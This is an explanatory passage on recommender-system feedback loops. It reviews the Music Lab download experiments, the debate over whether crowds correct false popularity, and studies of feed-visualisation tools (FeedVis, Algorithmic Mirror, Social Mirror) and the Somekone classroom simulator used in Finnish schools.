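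The error doesn't necessarily grow. If the site based its next prediction only on ratings like this one, it would predict 3.3, the next viewers with the same opinion would submit 3.09, and the error would soon be negligible. But this correction depends on people continuing to watch the film. If the site wrongly predicts 1.5 stars, the film drops out of the recommendations, and few people see it or submit ratings that could correct the prediction.

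### Eight histories of one music market

The Music Lab, a website offering free songs by unknown bands, provided a whole market with the comparison group that a single viewer whose rating has drifted lacks. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built it for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They wanted to know why hit songs are so much more successful than the rest, yet so hard for experts to predict.

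14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website popular with teenagers. Each saw a menu of 48 songs and could listen to, rate and download any of them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. About 700 people were in each world, and about 1,400 were in the group without counts.

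The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. The second version listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. That column is a very simple recommender, since it orders songs for each new visitor by what earlier visitors downloaded.

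Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its popularity among people choosing on their own, and estimated it from the group without counts. In both versions of the experiment, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Inequality was greater still when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song won 5% of downloads in one world and 1% in another, that pair contributes four percentage points. For comparison, they split the group that saw no counts into two random halves a thousand times, because two groups will never choose exactly alike even when nobody influences them. The worlds differed more than the halves did, especially in the version with the ordered list. "Lockdown",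 by 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs among people who chose without counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another.

The quality of the songs still affected their success. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A repeat of the experiment with people who differed a good deal in age, behaviour and musical taste produced similar results.

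Every count shown in those worlds was accurate. A visitor who saw "Lockdown" at the top could correctly conclude that it had the most downloads, but couldn't know how many of those downloads happened because the song was already ahead. Salganik and colleagues didn't tell participants how the experiment was designed. Participants thought they were taking part in a study of musical taste and didn't know that seven other charts existed. Only the researchers could compare the charts, which was the only way to see the loop.

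True counts may even make a loop harder to notice. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people see of each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, which makes success look predictable in retrospect. Outside a laboratory, people have no parallel worlds to compare, so they can't see whether something else would have become popular.

### Turning the chart upside down

If songs attract downloads because they are popular, false popularity should work as well as real popularity. Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray*, using a new Music Lab with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they let real download counts build up and then inverted them. The most downloaded song swapped counts and list positions with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on. Visitors' later downloads added to the false totals.

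For most songs, false perceptions of popularity became true over time. But the very best songs recovered, so the inverted ranking didn't last for the market as a whole. Visitors also downloaded less music in the inverted worlds.

That drop in downloads is good evidence that accurate download counts had been helping people. In the original experiments, the median visitor listened to one of the 48 songs. When people listen to so little, where they start matters a great deal, and accurate counts sent them to songs that others had tried and wanted to keep. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a recent study of people who follow crowds, gives the example of a queue outside a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, which is a fair sign that the food is good. Following others is sensible when they know more than you do, but a queue becomes a poor guide when most of the people in it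 joined because of the queue.

Researchers disagree about how far false popularity persists. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. A fake upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised the comment's final rating by 25%, whereas readers corrected the fake downvotes. Crowds may therefore be more easily misled by unearned praise than by unfair criticism, which is a problem for any site where most of the visible signals are likes.

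### When a crowd corrects its own mistake

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the main reply to the Music Lab, van de Rijt (2019) argues that a false lead usually wears off if people remain free to choose. A worse option can keep its lead only if the share of people now choosing it is at least as large as the share who chose it before, which requires very strong social influence.

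Van de Rijt gives the example of an option, A, that only 15% of people would choose on their own, but that by accident attracts 95% of the first group. If later people settle halfway between their own taste and the visible count, 55% of the next group choose A. With equal groups, the total falls to 75%. Carrying the same rule forward gives the following:

| Groups so far | Share of A in the latest group | Share of A in the total on screen |
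|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 40% | 59% |
| 5 | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 35% | 51% |
| 7 | 33% | 49% |

Most newcomers prefer option B by the third group, but option A stays ahead in the total on the screen until the seventh. Anyone reading the total during that time would be wrong about what people currently choose. A designer could avoid this by showing recent choices separately from the running total.

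Van de Rijt reanalysed data from six earlier sets of experiments and found this pattern in all of them. The effects were often small. In one experiment, people saw petitions with either more than a million signatures or fewer than a hundred, and the larger number raised the chance of signing only from 62% to 67%. In the inverted music worlds, the swap had put the less appealing song ahead in 20 pairs, and in every pair the better song was gaining ground when the experiment ended. The best song was displayed at the bottom with the lowest count. Even so, the second half of visitors downloaded it at least as often as the worst song, with 75 downloads against 74 in one world and 99 against 58 in the other.

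The original eight worlds also moved closer to the ranking that people produced without counts. Van de Rijt measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. In the grid version, the correlations rose from between 0.57 and 0.69 for the first half of downloads to between 0.73 and 0.81 for the second half. Random samples from people choosing alone scored 0.79 for the second half, so the worlds were nearly as close to that ranking. With the ordered list, one of the eight worlds moved further from it.

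This makes the Music Lab results somewhat less dramatic but doesn't overturn the main findings. Van de Rijt accepts that visible counts made the hits bigger and that songs won very different shares in different worlds. He argues that, given enough time, the song people prefer on their own should end up ranked above the one they don't. But most charts, feeds and news stories turn over quickly, so a song that would have recovered after another 2,000 visitors may not get them.

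To follow a correction from start to finish, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people online to choose between two options in seven questions, with subjects ranging from wallpaper patterns to imaginary film-star candidates for president. Some people saw no counts, while others saw false counts showing about 93% support for the option that fewer people preferred. The first hundred people shown false counts chose that option about half the time. Later people chose it less often, and by the end it had lost its majority in all seven questions.

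### What happens when popularity decides what people see

In that experiment everyone could pick either option, however unpopular it was, whereas a recommender may never show an item with few clicks. Van de Rijt also tested a version of this, in which a new participant saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If the two had picked different options, the participant chose between them. If both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that option again without asking anybody.

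The table shows the share of people who chose the less preferred option. The last column includes only people who had a choice.

| Question | No counts | False counts, both options open to all | False counts, exposure follows popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
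| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Elections | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Green ideas | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

For elections and green ideas, the worse option locked in: its lead stopped shrinking, and the chance of even seeing the alternative fell towards zero. It may seem odd that 53.6% should be enough to protect a lead of 93%. The reason lies in the rule for exposure. Let x be the option's current share and c the chance that somebody picks it when both options are on offer. Two predecessors both chose it with probability x², and they chose differently with probability 2x(1 − x), so the expected share among the next entries is

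x² + 2x(1 − x)c

Subtracting x gives the change, x(1 − x)(2c − 1), which is positive whenever c is above one half. When everyone can choose either option, a false lead of 93% lasts only if at least 93% of newcomers follow the crowd, but when exposure follows popularity, a little over half is enough. At a share of 93%, the two predecessors disagree only 13% of the time, so about seven times out of eight newcomers have no choice.

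The rule is harsher than most real feeds, which mix in new and less popular items and draw on far more than two people's choices. It also caused lock-in in only two of seven questions. But it suggests that a popularity count, like a list of one's own likes, should be accompanied by the number of times the item was shown. A song labelled "Downloaded 900 times" could have been offered to 1,000 people or to a million. Displaying both numbers would still influence people, but it would at least let them see that the service helped produce the result.

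## Showing people their feed, their history and their network: FeedVis, Algorithmic Mirror and Social Mirror

A personal feed doesn't show what the recommender left out. FeedVis, a Facebook application from 2015, showed users the missing posts. Algorithmic Mirror maps everything a person has watched on YouTube, and Social Mirror let Twitter users look for their own accounts on a map of about 900 politically active accounts. FeedVis and Algorithmic Mirror use one person's data, while Social Mirror uses a population's. None of the three projects measured whether people's tastes had changed, though one Algorithmic Mirror user came close to asking that question.

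### The posts Facebook left out

In *“I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]”*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and social class. Before showing them FeedVis, the researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. The answers and the rest of the interview showed that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) didn't know an algorithm was filtering their feed. When these people missed a post, they put it down to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

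FeedVis then showed them two columns, one with every post from their friends over the past week or less and the other with only the posts Facebook had put in their feed. Another screen sorted friends by the share of their posts that had reached the feed. One participant compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*.

Several people discovered that they had mistaken the recommender's filtering for their friends' choices. Seven had assumed that certain friends didn't post. One thought a friend had closed her account because of family troubles, and others had decided that a friend wasn't close enough to share things with them. Such a mistake could sustain itself, since somebody who thinks a friend has gone quiet may stop visiting her page, which makes the recommender even less likely to show her posts.

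The column of all posts is a good way to show people that software selects what they see, but it is less good as a picture of Facebook without the algorithm, because people write with the algorithm in mind. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked commercial keywords higher. Friends may have written some of the posts in the "unfiltered" column, and held back others, because of how their earlier posts had fared.

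Nineteen participants were unhappy or angry about what they had missed, especially posts from family. But when they could correct the algorithm, they moved only 17% of the sampled posts between "shown" and "hidden". They moved 43% of their friends between "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown". More than half came to appreciate the filter during the session. Many noticed that the hidden posts were often exchanges between friends, such as birthday wishes, that had nothing to do with them.

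### Working it out without a tool

Fifteen participants knew about the algorithm before the study. Three had heard about it from other people or the news, but most had worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than others, and most had also found that liking a friend's posts or visiting their page brought more posts from that friend. Seven had reasoned that with so much material on Facebook, something had to be filtering it.

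People who knew about the algorithm were more active on Facebook, visiting an average of 27 times a day against 7 for the others. They had not been members for noticeably longer, and they didn't have more friends or a more heavily filtered feed.

All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filtering. Facebook shows page managers how many people had each post in their feeds, and these participants had seen that some posts reached many more people than others. Although Facebook didn't design this aggregate data to teach users anything, it seems to have led them to suspect that their personal feeds were filtered too. But seven is a very small sample, and people who run pages may be the kind of users who would have found out anyway.

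As they explored FeedVis, participants also guessed at how the algorithm chose what to show them. Researchers call such informal beliefs folk theories. Eslami and six colleagues collected ten of them in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). The table groups them by what people thought decided the feed, using Quartz's descriptions from *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*.

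| What decides the feed | Theory | What people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Own actions | Personal Engagement | Interacting with a friend brings more of that friend |
| | Control Panel | Hiding things and changing settings keeps them away |
| Other people's reactions | Global Popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people |
| The friend | Narcissus | People like oneself appear more |
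| | Loud and Quiet Friends | Frequent posters can bury everybody else |
| | Fresh Blood | New friends appear more |
| The post | Format | Plain text reaches more people than photos or videos |
| | Original Content | One's own photo spreads further than a shared one |
| Something else | Randomness | Facebook picks a share of posts by chance |
| | Eye of Providence | Facebook perceives everything and nobody can know how |

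The first two theories amount to knowing that a user's own behaviour affects which posts are selected. Global Popularity adds other people's behaviour, but it concerns crowds in general and doesn't include the idea of learning from people with similar records. None of the ten theories describes effects that build up over months, or a feed that changes what a person wants. The researchers had asked how Facebook picked posts, so people had little reason to mention either. But FeedVis also covered a week of posts at most, which is too short a period to help people much in thinking about a process that takes a year.

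A folk theory can be wrong and still useful. Quartz recounts a 1986 study of home heating in which some people wrongly thought a thermostat worked like a tap, letting out more heat the further it was turned. In some cases they used less energy than people with the correct idea. With Facebook, the more common problem was that a theory didn't suggest anything people could do. When researchers asked participants how they would change their feeds, the participants drew only on the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories, and eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it.

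### Liking a post in order to steer the feed

Two to six months later, Eslami and colleagues emailed the participants to ask what had changed, and 30 replied. The paper puts the share who reported using Facebook differently at 83%, but it also counts nine people who reported no change, which would make it 70%. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends. One had become choosier about liking posts because each like would affect what appeared later, a clear example of the second level of recognition.

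The email may have prompted some of these answers. It asked people whether they had changed anything and gave two examples, liking more posts and switching to the "Most Recent" setting. Both appeared in the replies, and switching to "Most Recent" was one of the most common answers. The researchers had no comparison group and no record of what people did. People who had lost interest were also probably less likely to reply.

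If people changed their behaviour, they also changed the data that Facebook learned from. Some participants had begun liking posts just to keep a friend in their feed. One person in the 2016 paper usually hid things after liking them, because liking something didn't mean wanting to hear about it all the time. A recommender that treats every like as a sign that someone wants more similar posts will misjudge what these people want. People who understand the loop are therefore still in it, and their clicks may become a worse guide to what they enjoy.

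Most respondents were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before. Six were less satisfied, mainly because they now worried about what they were missing, and one had given up Facebook.

### A map of everything a person has watched

*Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) showed people a much longer period of their viewing. Fourteen adults who used YouTube every day downloaded their viewing records from Google and uploaded them to the tool. Each person had watched about 20,000 to 40,000 videos, over an average of three years and a maximum of ten.

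A language model turns each video's transcript into a long list of numbers, so that transcripts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool reduces each list to two coordinates and plots the video as a dot. Videos on related topics form clusters, which another model labels. A slider lets the user pick a period or play the whole history month by month.

Twelve of the 14 used the slider, and one described it as "watching myself grow". Twelve also reflected on whether their viewing fitted their goals and interests. One woman was shocked by how much time she had spent on videos she didn't really want to watch. She compared YouTube to eating junk food with no mirror to show what it was doing to her. She had learned something about her behaviour, but not that her preferences had been shaped. If anything, she assumed that her wants had stayed the same while her viewing drifted away from them.

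Another participant wondered whether her map had changed "because I changed it" or because of the algorithm "or some other external thing".

A user can't tell from her viewing history why her viewing changed, any more than she could from a rising click rate. Suppose a cluster of climbing videos appears on her map in the spring of 2022. The cluster would look the same whether a new climbing gym had opened, YouTube had made a better guess about her interests, or her taste had really changed.

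The tool offers one useful clue by colouring videos that a person found by searching differently from other videos. If the searches for climbing came first, the interest probably didn't begin with a YouTube recommendation. If the recommended videos came first, it's unclear whether they prompted the interest, since the person might have taken up climbing that spring anyway. To learn more, she would need a comparison group and a record of the climbing videos that YouTube had offered and she had ignored.

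The map is also a guess at how YouTube profiles its users. Kondo and colleagues call the method "hypothetical inference" because they had no access to YouTube's algorithm. Nine participants found the results accurate, but the tool groups videos by what people say in them, whereas collaborative filtering groups them by who watches them. Collaborative filtering might put a bread-baking video beside one about old motorbikes because the same people enjoy both, while Algorithmic Mirror would place them far apart. A map made from one person's history contains no data about other viewers, so it can't show how they affect the recommendations.

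Even the clusters can mislead. Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, extended the tool to TikTok and Netflix and tried it with 27 people aged 12 to 16. In early versions, each platform's videos formed a separate cluster because Netflix synopses, TikTok captions and YouTube descriptions are written in very different styles, even when the subject is the same. Users could easily have concluded that they were different people on different platforms. The researchers had a language model rewrite all the descriptions in one style before drawing the map. On the tool's website, also called *Algorithmic Mirror*, the MIT Media Lab and Oxford Internet Institute warn that the map "shows what you watched, not who you are".

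The teenagers realised how much data platforms had collected about them, and for how long. In both studies, a researcher interviewed people about the map, and one adult doubted that they could have made full use of it alone. The adults all had university degrees, and Kondo and colleagues did not check whether anyone's viewing changed afterwards.

### Looking for oneself among 900 accounts

Social Mirror is the only one of the three tools that showed people a population. Its makers, Gillani, Yuan and colleagues, also ran a randomised experiment, described in *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (2018). They started with 1.1 million Twitter users who had discussed the 2016 US presidential election and kept about 32,000, each of whom followed and was followed by at least four others in that group. The map showed roughly 900 of the best-connected accounts as dots, with lines between mutual followers.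 Accounts with many connections in common sat close together.

A user could turn the map, zoom in and read what people in different parts of it had tweeted about the election. In the central task, the user clicked on the dot they believed was their own account. The tool then showed their true position and how many steps away their guess was. It also gave them a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly their connections were divided between left and right. Gillani and colleagues hoped that seeing the whole of a divided network, and having to find their own place in it, would make people humbler about their views and more willing to follow others.

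They invited 1,273 people by direct message, and 93 took part, for a median of under six minutes. The software randomly gave 32 of them a grey map and 26 a map coloured by political leaning, with blue for left and red for right. The other 35 got the coloured map and up to five suggested accounts from the opposite side, and could watch their diversity score rise as they selected accounts. All three groups saw this score, so even the people with the grey map learned something about their own connections.

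Participants answered four survey questions on a five-point scale, before and after, and 53 people completed both rounds. The researchers also checked whom participants followed over the next three weeks.

| What people saw | Belief that most political contacts share one's views | Interest in talking to someone who doesn't | Diversity of accounts followed, after 1 week | Diversity, after 3 weeks |
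|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey map | +0.11 | 0 | −0.001 | +0.002 |
| Coloured map | +0.53 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Coloured map and suggested accounts | −0.17 | −0.18 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

People with the coloured map became more convinced that their contacts agreed with them, by 0.42 points more than people with the grey one (p = 0.08, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance alone about 8% of the time). Yet three weeks later, the accounts they followed were slightly less diverse than those of the grey-map group, by 0.004 (p = 0.04). Adding suggested accounts reversed the shift in belief, leaving that group 0.71 points below the people who had only the coloured map (p = 0.01), even though just seven of the 35 followed a suggestion. Their connections were a little more diverse after one week, but the gain had disappeared by the third. They had also become slightly less interested in talking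 to somebody who disagreed with them.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The changes in whom people followed are tiny. Gillani and colleagues measured diversity with Shannon's entropy, which for two sides is

diversity = −p ln p − q ln q

where p and q are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when everyone is on one side and 0.69 when the split is even. The coloured-map group followed a median of 667 accounts, and its average diversity of 0.47 corresponds to a split of about 82 to 18. Somebody with that list who swaps one account from the smaller side for one from the larger lowers the score by about 0.002. So the group's fall over three weeks is equivalent to each person replacing a single account, and the other half of the 0.004 gap comes from a rise among people with the grey map.

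The survey results depend on very few people. About 18 people with the coloured map finished both surveys, so seven or eight of them moving up one step on the scale would produce an extra 0.42 points.

Dropout rates also differed between the groups. Judging by the answers to a question about gender, about 18 of the 26 people with the coloured map finished, but only 16 of the 35 who also got suggestions. If people dropped out because the suggestions annoyed them, those who remained in each group were no longer comparable, even though the software had assigned them at random.

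Gillani and colleagues also estimated 14 effects by comparing the three groups on four survey questions and on their following behaviour in each of three weeks. If the maps had no effect, one or two of these estimates would still have passed the paper's loosest threshold, p < 0.1, by chance. Six passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, but they aren't independent evidence because the weekly figures track the same people.

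The effects on following disappeared when the researchers compared participants with 81 similar users they had never contacted. None of the three groups differed significantly from these users after one, two or three weeks. The researchers also found no effect on the political slant of the links people shared. The comparison is imperfect, because participants had chosen to accept an invitation and most people hadn't. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the coloured map drove people deeper into their own political camp. A few minutes with the map probably changed some people's beliefs about their contacts and had little effect on their behaviour.

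The invitation may also have influenced those beliefs. It said that many politically active Twitter users embed themselves in echo chambers, and the map then showed people what looked like one.

The bigger problem for the question of feedback loops is that Social Mirror mapped follow ties, which people had mostly chosen for themselves. One person who replied to the recruitment message wrote of systematically avoiding anyone who repeated left-wing talking points, which alone would produce a one-sided network. A recommender can affect whom people follow, as the experiment on X's feeds found, but Social Mirror couldn't separate the recommender's influence from the user's own. The survey didn't ask about algorithms. The paper's best account of a loop comes from someone who replied to the recruitment message, explaining that busy people mostly watch what they agree with, and that algorithms pick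 up on this and recommend more of it.

### When people learn something and carry on as before

Gillani and colleagues suggest that people who saw the coloured map may have felt that admitting the imbalance was enough. They add that the suggested accounts came with little information about why anyone would want to follow them. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Some of the people they wrote to also rejected the idea that one-sided connections need fixing, and someone with that view can fully believe the map and still see no reason to act on it.

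In *A Pedagogically Demonstrative Model Visualizing the Pathway from Online Interactions*, Khan, Pennington and Knijnenburg (2026) found a different reason for doing nothing. They drew a three-layer diagram with lines running from data sources, such as searches and YouTube videos, to the interests that a language model had inferred from them, and on to products it would recommend. They tried it with six people aged 15 to 19, all of whom looked at the first author's data.

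The participants understood more afterwards. One boy had wondered why he still saw advertisements for computer parts a year after he stopped building computers, and he now realised companies could still be using his old records. But the participants expected to change little. They didn't think they could avoid search engines, video sites and maps, so knowing how these services used their data gave them nothing practical to do. Only six people took part, and they were predicting their own behaviour in an interview. Still, they reached a conclusion about their own lives after seeing somebody else's data.

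Understanding may not change people's opinions of an algorithm's decisions either. Eslamimehdiabadi (2019), who publishes as Eslami, reports in *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* that more information about how an algorithm filtered reviews helped people understand its decisions but did not change whether they agreed with them.

FeedVis had the most encouraging results, perhaps mainly because its users had something easy to do. They could sort their feeds by date or visit a neglected friend's page, and they saw the effect quickly. People given Social Mirror's grey or coloured map got a low score but no suggestion for raising it.

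### Drawing the bubble

A filter bubble is a feed so closely fitted to a person's known interests that it shows nothing else. In *Providing awareness, explanation and control of personalized filtering*, Nagulendra and Vassileva (2015) showed users of a small social network their filter bubble as a large bubble on the screen. Circles inside it stood for the topics or friends the user was seeing, and circles outside stood for those the system had hidden. Users could change the feed by dragging a circle across the bubble's edge.

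The first five students to try the display often misread it. Of their 40 remarks on what the circles showed about their friends' interests, 24 were wrong, typically because they mistook a topic inside the bubble for something a friend liked. The researchers then changed some labels and tested the display online with two groups of 163 people. On average, people scored 70% on understanding it without help and 81% with explanatory text. They scored highest on how to control the filter and lowest on why it had hidden things.

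Eleven graduate students from the researchers' own laboratory used the system for three weeks. Nine of them dragged something into the bubble, and the group trusted the system more after using it. Four then reported that their areas of interest had expanded and that more posts were appearing. Their answers could mean that they had developed new tastes or only that the feed covered more topics, and the questionnaire couldn't distinguish the two. Nagulendra and Vassileva measured whether people understood the picture, and understanding a picture is easier than understanding how a system changes over time. Their filter also used a model of each user's interests and friendships, so strangers' clicks had no influence that needed explaining.

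A simple picture had no clear benefit in a preliminary experiment from 2019. Participants liked and reposted tweets by members of Congress in a simulated feed, and each action brought more tweets from that member's party on the next page. Some participants saw a ring beside the feed that turned redder or bluer as they clicked. They did not understand the algorithm significantly better than those who saw a blank space instead, though the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit.

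People may also already understand more than a diagram can teach them. Before seeing Khan and colleagues' diagram, a 16-year-old girl guessed that companies might compare her data with that of people around her to work out what she would like. The researchers give this as an example of a rudimentary understanding, but it describes collaborative filtering fairly well. Their diagram couldn't have developed her idea because it traced only one person's data from beginning to end. It did rate how common each interest was among similar people, but a language model had made up the ratings without using anyone else's data. She would have needed something closer to a classroom map of users, with her own dot among her classmates', to see the comparison she had in mind.

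## Showing a whole class its shared data: the Somekone study in Finnish schools

Researchers at three Finnish universities have built roughly that map. Their classroom simulator, Somekone (Finnish for "social media machine"), gives pupils an Instagram-like feed and projects the whole class's profiles onto a screen, with similar pupils close together. In spring 2024 they used it in lessons with 209 pupils, and asked the pupils before and after how other people's activity affects what one person sees. This is the most direct test so far of whether seeing data about a population helps people recognise a feedback loop, although the map was only one part of four hours of teaching.

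### How a like moves a dot

The feed draws on 727 pictures that two classes of eighth-graders chose and labelled (Pope, Kahila and colleagues, 2024, *An Educational Tool for Learning about Social Media Tracking, Profiling, and Recommendation*). Pupils can like, share or comment on a picture, react with an emoji, or follow whoever posted it. They usually work in pairs, with one browsing while the other watches a live log of everything the software records, including how long each picture stays on the screen and when the pupil browsing does nothing.

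The software turns these actions into an engagement score for each picture. In an example from a later paper by Pope, Kahila and colleagues, *An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students AI-Driven Profiling*, a picture scores 3 out of 10 when a user looks at it for 7.1 seconds and likes it. In the 2024 paper, a picture of a microphone scores 10 after a user shares it with friends, comments on it, follows its creator and adds a heart-eyes emoji.

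The scores and the pictures' labels then produce a profile, which is a list of numbers showing how strongly the pupil has engaged with each topic. To compare two pupils, the software calculates the cosine similarity of their lists, a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose Aino's profile is 8 for cats and 2 for music, Eetu's is 4 and 1, and Leo's is 2 and 8. Aino and Eetu have a similarity of 1, the maximum, because their interests are in the same proportions, even though Eetu has been half as active. Aino and Leo have a similarity of only 0.47.

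Now Leo likes some cat pictures, which raises his figure for cats from 2 to 6 and his similarity to Aino to 0.78. On the projected map, the lines between pupils act like springs that are shorter for more similar profiles, so the two dots move closer together. Pictures that Leo liked also become more likely to appear in Aino's feed, although she hasn't touched her phone.

The software selects candidate pictures based on what similar pupils engaged with, which topics the pupil likes, and which pictures are popular or tend to attract the same people. It also occasionally picks pictures at random. The partner's device shows the next five pictures in the queue, with a reason for each. Somekone combines explanations of individual recommendations with aggregate data about other users and a display of the user's own influence.

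Somekone also has a heat map of the whole picture collection, which marks the pictures a pupil is likely to see and those the feed will probably never show them. Pupils can change how the recommender works, for example by making it less personalised or more random, and see the heat map change. This lets them compare what different recommenders would show the same person, which YouTube and Facebook users can't do. The comparison doesn't show how a different feed would have changed that person's tastes. Vartiainen and colleagues, who ran the 2024 study, don't mention using the heat map or these settings in the lessons they tested, so these features may have had no effect on their results.

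### Four hours in twelve classrooms

*Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children’s Understanding* (Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues, 2024) describes two workshops of one and a half to two hours each. The workshops took place in seven fifth-grade and five eighth-grade classes, with pupils aged 11 to 15.

Only the second workshop used Somekone. The first used a profiling game, which Kahila, Vartiainen and colleagues present as a standalone classroom activity in *Enhancing Understanding of Data Traces and Profiling Among K–9 Students*. Pairs of pupils received clues about a mystery person's online activity, such as music, searches and shared locations, and built up a profile of that person. The class then compared the profiles on the teacher's screen and discussed what platforms could infer from the pupils' own activity.

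In the second workshop, the pupils browsed Somekone, studied the log, the profiles and the upcoming pictures, and watched clusters form on the projected map. The teacher then gave a presentation on commercial tracking, profiling and recommendation. Finally, the pupils wrote letters to decision-makers about what should change.

The researchers told pupils to use a nickname and to imagine browsing as somebody else, because everyone's activity would appear on the classroom screen. This was a sensible way to protect privacy, but it meant that a pupil who saw "horses" growing in a profile was often looking at an invented character's tastes.

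### What the pupils wrote about Jarmo

The test asked about Jarmo, a fictional person who uses Instagram every day. Pupils explained in their own words how Instagram works out what he is like, how other users' activity affects what it recommends to him, and how it gets him to spend more and more time there. Answers came from 183 pupils before the workshops and 191 about a week after the second one. Most answers were one or two sentences long.

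The table shows the answers about other users' influence.

| What the answer contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or something irrelevant or wrong | 57.4% | 35.6% |
| Other users in general, such as what is popular | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| People of a similar age or with other details in common | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Contact between users, such as following or sharing | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| People with similar profiles or patterns of engagement | 2.7% | 16.2% |

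Only the last row describes collaborative filtering, and the number of pupils in it rose from five to 31. One eighth-grader explained that Instagram might show Jarmo dogs because other people who like cats have also liked dogs. The same pupil then wrote that an ice hockey fan would get football because both are sports. This second explanation is closer to matching items by subject, so the pupil may have merged two ways of recommending.

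Older pupils made most of the progress in that row. The share who mentioned similar profiles or engagement rose from 3.0% to 28.6% among eighth-graders, but only from 2.6% to 9.1% among fifth-graders. (The paper's appendix prints these figures under the wrong question, but the totals match the main text.) Irrelevant, wrong or missing answers fell by about 22 percentage points in both grades. By the end, the younger pupils more often made a general remark about other users, which suggests they understood that other people matter but not how.

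The categories rank answers by how closely they match the mechanism in the lesson, which isn't always the same as how true they are. A pupil who wrote that Instagram shows what is popular gave a correct but incomplete answer, and Somekone itself uses popularity among other things. An answer that Instagram recommends car pictures because Jarmo has watched car pictures went in the first row, with the irrelevant and wrong answers, because it left out other users. That pupil understood the second level of recognition, that a person's own behaviour feeds the selection, but had not shown the third. If any relevant mention of other users counts, the share rises from 43% to 64%, a larger gain in percentage points than in the last row but a much smaller multiple.

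Pupils also got better at describing the data platforms collect. The share who named a wide range rose from 9.8% to 30.9%.

The question about how Instagram gets Jarmo to stay longer comes closest to the fourth level, effects that build up over time. The share of answers in the question's top category rose from 0.5% (one pupil) to 9.4% (18 pupils). But that category covers several ideas, including provoking people with content they hate, suggesting something new, and showing what similar users liked, so a pupil could reach it without describing a cycle. The most common answer, both before and after, was that Instagram recommends things Jarmo likes.

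Traces of the fourth level appear elsewhere. When asked how Instagram gets to know Jarmo, a fifth-grader added that if he eagerly follows someone, the app recommends "ever more really similar content". The pupil was describing a feed becoming more one-sided, but didn't explain why it does. Asking pupils how Jarmo's feed might look after a year, and why, would have tested this level directly.

### Feeling informed and being able to explain

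The pupils also used a five-point scale to rate 11 statements about their own understanding and control. Vartiainen and colleagues found statistically significant improvements on nine of the 11. The effect size, d, is the change in the average rating, measured in standard deviations.

| What pupils said they knew | Agreed before | Agreed after | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How social media collects information about users | 65% | 91% | 0.63 |
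| That platforms try to maximise their use | 65% | 87% | 0.54 |
| How content recommendation works | 52% | 80% | 0.46 |
| That other users' actions affect their own recommendations | 51% | 73% | 0.44 |
| What the collected information can be used for | 51% | 73% | 0.40 |

These figures look far better than the written answers. After the lessons, 73% said they were aware of other users' influence, but 36% gave no relevant answer when asked to explain it. These add up to more than 100%, so at least about one pupil in twelve must have done both. A few may just have disliked writing. Still, a study that only asked people whether a display had made them aware of the loop would have reported a much more positive result.

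### How much of the gain came from the map

The lessons as a whole probably caused most of the improvement. The number of pupils describing similar profiles rose from five to 31, and it's hard to think what else would have raised it that much in so short a time. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice, or from pupils talking about social media at home after the first test.

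A bigger difficulty is working out which part of the lessons helped. The profiling game had already introduced using other people's profiles to predict someone's interests, and the teacher's presentation covered recommendation again. The pupils also discussed everything in pairs. Some may have learned about similar users from watching dots move on the map, and others from something the teacher said. A test between the two workshops would at least have separated the effect of the game from that of Somekone, but the study didn't include one.

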